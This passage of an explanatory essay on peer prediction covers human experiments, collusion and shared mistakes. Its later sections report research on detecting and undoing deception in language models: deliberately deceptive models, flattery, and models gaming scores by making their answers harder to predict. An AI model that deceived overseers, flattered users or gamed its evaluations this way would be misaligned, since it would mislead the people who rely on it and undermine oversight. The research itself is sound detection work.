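|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared answer pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% (M&M's) | 5% or fewer |
| Both shared answers pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (gummy bears) | Fewer than 4% |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | About $0.90 | $0.80 | Not applicable | None |
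| Unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Fewer than 2% | None |
| Fixed payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | Not applicable | Two thirds of players were always honest |

Players couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of earlier claims, and many coordinated within 20 rounds. When agreeing on either candy paid the same, they favored gummy bears, which were slightly more common. In the two versions that made unanimous claims unattractive, players mostly stopped coordinating but didn't become honest. In the third version, more than half used a strategy close to choosing at random, perhaps because the payment rule was hard to understand.

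This is strong evidence that an honest equilibrium doesn't guarantee honest behavior. It is weaker evidence that fixed payments work better in general, because players with a fixed payment also played alone and had nobody to coordinate with. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also objects that telling the truth took no effort in this game. A fixed payment gives a reviewer no reason to read a long essay carefully.

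Other tests of the Bayesian truth serum were more favorable. Leslie John and colleagues surveyed psychologists in 2012 about questionable research practices, and more of them admitted to these practices when the survey used the serum. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, a third of which were invented. The serum's scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the invented items, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

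In a study of another peer prediction method by Faltings and colleagues, uninformative equilibria didn't appear to be a problem. Shnayder and colleagues note that participants had many possible answers, which made it harder to coordinate on one. Garcin and Faltings (2014) found in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, in opinion polls on the swissnoise website. Peer prediction could also handle a much broader range of questions.

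The way researchers choose the peers can make a test too easy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* criticizes a 2020 study of long-term forecasting for comparing participants' reports with averages from an earlier tournament. The forecasters in that tournament had an incentive to be truthful, so participants had no chance to coordinate on anything other than truthful reports.

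### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Subtracting chance agreement stops people from profiting by giving the same answer every time, but it doesn't stop them from basing their answers on something easier to observe than quality. Suppose half of a class's essays are good, half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Students who read an essay judge its quality correctly 80% of the time.

If everyone reads the essays, two students agree 68% of the time on the same essay and 50% of the time on different essays, so each earns 0.18 per essay. If everyone calls long essays good and short ones bad without reading them, they agree 100% of the time on the same essay and 50% of the time on different ones, so each earns 0.5. If only one student reads while the others judge by length, that student earns nothing, because length is unrelated to quality.

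An instructor can respond by grading some essays and scoring students against those grades. Suppose the instructor checks a share c of the essays and uses peer scoring for the rest. When everyone else goes by length, a student gains by reading only if

0.3c > 0.5(1 − c),

which requires checking more than 62.5% of the essays. If the unchecked essays paid a fixed amount instead, reading would pay for any c above zero, as long as it took no effort. With effort, both kinds of payment would need more checking, but peer scoring would still need more than a fixed amount. This fits the subtitle of *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, which is "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse".

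Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks too wasteful at the scale required. They prove that under their rule, even a small chance that a peer is a trustworthy evaluator makes honest effort essentially the only equilibrium. In their model, someone who makes no effort can only guess, so coordinating without effort earns nothing and a small reward for honesty is enough to change behavior. The essay example differs because people can earn a high reward by coordinating on length.

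A hierarchy of graders can use a few trusted grades to encourage honesty among many students. In a scheme from 2015, an instructor's grades determine the rewards of students in the top layer, those students' grades determine the rewards of the next layer, and so on. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, each layer below it does too, and honesty is the only equilibrium. But students have to know which layer they are in, and the scheme does not treat all students alike.

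Shared mistakes are harder to correct because people may report them honestly. Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy showed in 2017 that people's predictions of others' answers can sometimes reveal such mistakes. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" is then more popular than people expected, at 40% instead of 25%, and it is correct. Many who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that others get this wrong. MIT News reports that choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, across questions on subjects from state capitals to skin diagnoses. The method can't help if nobody knows the right answer.

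### Reviewers with something else to gain

Peer prediction assumes that people care only about their payments. Suppose a restaurant critic also owns a competing restaurant and would gain $5 in business by calling a good meal bad. In the earlier example, this lie raises the critic's expected loss by 0.028 points, so each point would have to be worth more than about $176 to deter it. Miller and colleagues show that large enough payments can outweigh any fixed outside interest, but the designer needs to know how large that interest might be. A group that uses an impartial voting rule could add peer prediction to give voters a reason to judge carefully.

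Raters can also collude. To counter this, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing whose reports to compare only after everyone has reported, looking for suspicious patterns, and bringing in an outside expert if necessary. Raters can't all gain by colluding if they fund one another's payments, but the researchers don't settle whether a smaller group could profit at everyone else's expense.

A reviewer who knows a peer's tastes has another reason to be dishonest. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a grant panel who can tell how computer scientists will judge a proposal. If asked only for a personal opinion, the economist may shift it toward the computer scientists' view, like Prendergast's worker who reports what he thinks the manager has found. The remedy is to ask for separate ratings of the proposal from each discipline's point of view.

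### Language models as sources, targets and experts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Their January 2026 paper gives models three roles. A source and a target answer the same question separately. An expert, which can be a much weaker model, then estimates how likely the target's answer is, once after seeing the source's answer and once without it. The source earns

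log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer instead misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses the same amount. The participants take turns as source and target. To show the expert how their answers are related, the researchers provided three earlier questions that both participants had answered.

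The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right. A model that judges answers directly may accept a persuasive false one, but here the source must also help the expert predict an answer the target wrote independently.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium if all the models share a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium as long as there are many participants and experts, all drawn from the same varied population.

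Researchers tested peer prediction as a training method by first training Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores to answers with low ones. The scores came from an expert with only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the model being trained. The second round restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

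The experiment shows that a weak expert can help undo deceptive training, but not that the method can teach a model much it didn't already know. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, and three of the four participants that supplied answers were honest.

Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive versions of the same models. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. The researchers reason that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the source. An honest source then helps more and a deceptive one does more damage, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

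The pattern wasn't uniform. A 360-million-parameter expert gave the honest version of Qwen2.5 7B the higher score on 78.5% of questions. A larger expert, Qwen2.5 3B, did so on only 44.3%, which is worse than chance.

Most of the deceptive models were following a prompt that told them to deceive. The researchers also tested a model from the work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues described earlier, which had become misleading through ordinary preference training. Weaker experts were again better at identifying it.

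### Honest models that are wrong together

The method works best when most participants are honest. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. A weaker expert gave better results, and a model usually still scored higher by answering honestly than by switching to deception. But when three of the four were deceptive, direct comparisons between honest and deceptive copies gave mixed results.

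Honest models can also share a mistake. If several learned the same false claim from the same websites, one model's answer will help the expert predict the others' answers and will score well. A model that gives the correct answer may score lower because its answer makes theirs harder to predict. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it treats each model's own answer as its private signal, whether or not that answer is true.

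Qiu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the honest models resembling one another. The main pattern remained when participants came from different model families and when equal numbers were honest and deceptive. These checks make a preference for the majority's style a less likely explanation. They don't rule out shared mistakes, since different companies may train their models on much of the same text.

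The results varied widely by subject, which is a reason for caution. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The researchers suggest that models may disagree less in their prior beliefs about scientific subjects. Shared misconceptions could also contribute to the poor result for general knowledge, because a model can't correct a false belief there by working through the problem. The experiment didn't test this second explanation.

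Telling correct answers from incorrect ones was also harder than telling honest models from deceptive ones. The best expert's scores correlated at 0.19 with the correctness of individual answers, and the largest expert's at −0.16. An ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome lowers such correlations, but that can't explain the negative one. A developer with a capable and trustworthy judge may therefore do better to use it than peer prediction, which is more useful when the models being evaluated are much stronger than any such judge. The models in these experiments were mostly from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

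### Predicting peers and pleasing them

A source can be useful for predicting its peers without being popular with them. Suppose an audience is equally likely to enjoy or dislike each film. One critic agrees with the audience 80% of the time and another only 20% of the time. Once an expert has learned each critic's habits, either critic's review raises the probability of the more likely reaction from 50% to 80%. Both critics earn the same average score,

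0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

In a popularity contest, the audience would probably prefer the critic who agrees with it. A third critic who praises every film might also be popular, but would earn zero because the praise doesn't help predict how the audience will react to a particular film.

A better-informed source can also predict other people's mistakes. In Qiu and colleagues' example, someone who solves a tricky problem can guess where others will go wrong. Such a source could do well without repeating those mistakes, but only if the expert can infer from a correct answer what less informed participants would say.

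Peer prediction doesn't necessarily discourage flattery, however. If every model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses, a capable expert can predict this from the question alone. A model then earns almost nothing whether it agrees or disagrees with the user.

Whether honesty is the best strategy also depends on how developers use the scores. The usual proofs assume that people value each additional point equally, which isn't true if they need a certain score to pass. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules under which honesty gives people at least as good a chance of reaching any score as dishonesty would. Even this may not be enough if the highest score wins a prize, because a candidate's report also affects the scores of the rivals it is compared with. A candidate could then gain by making its answers harder to predict, if this lowered its rivals' scores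 more than its own.
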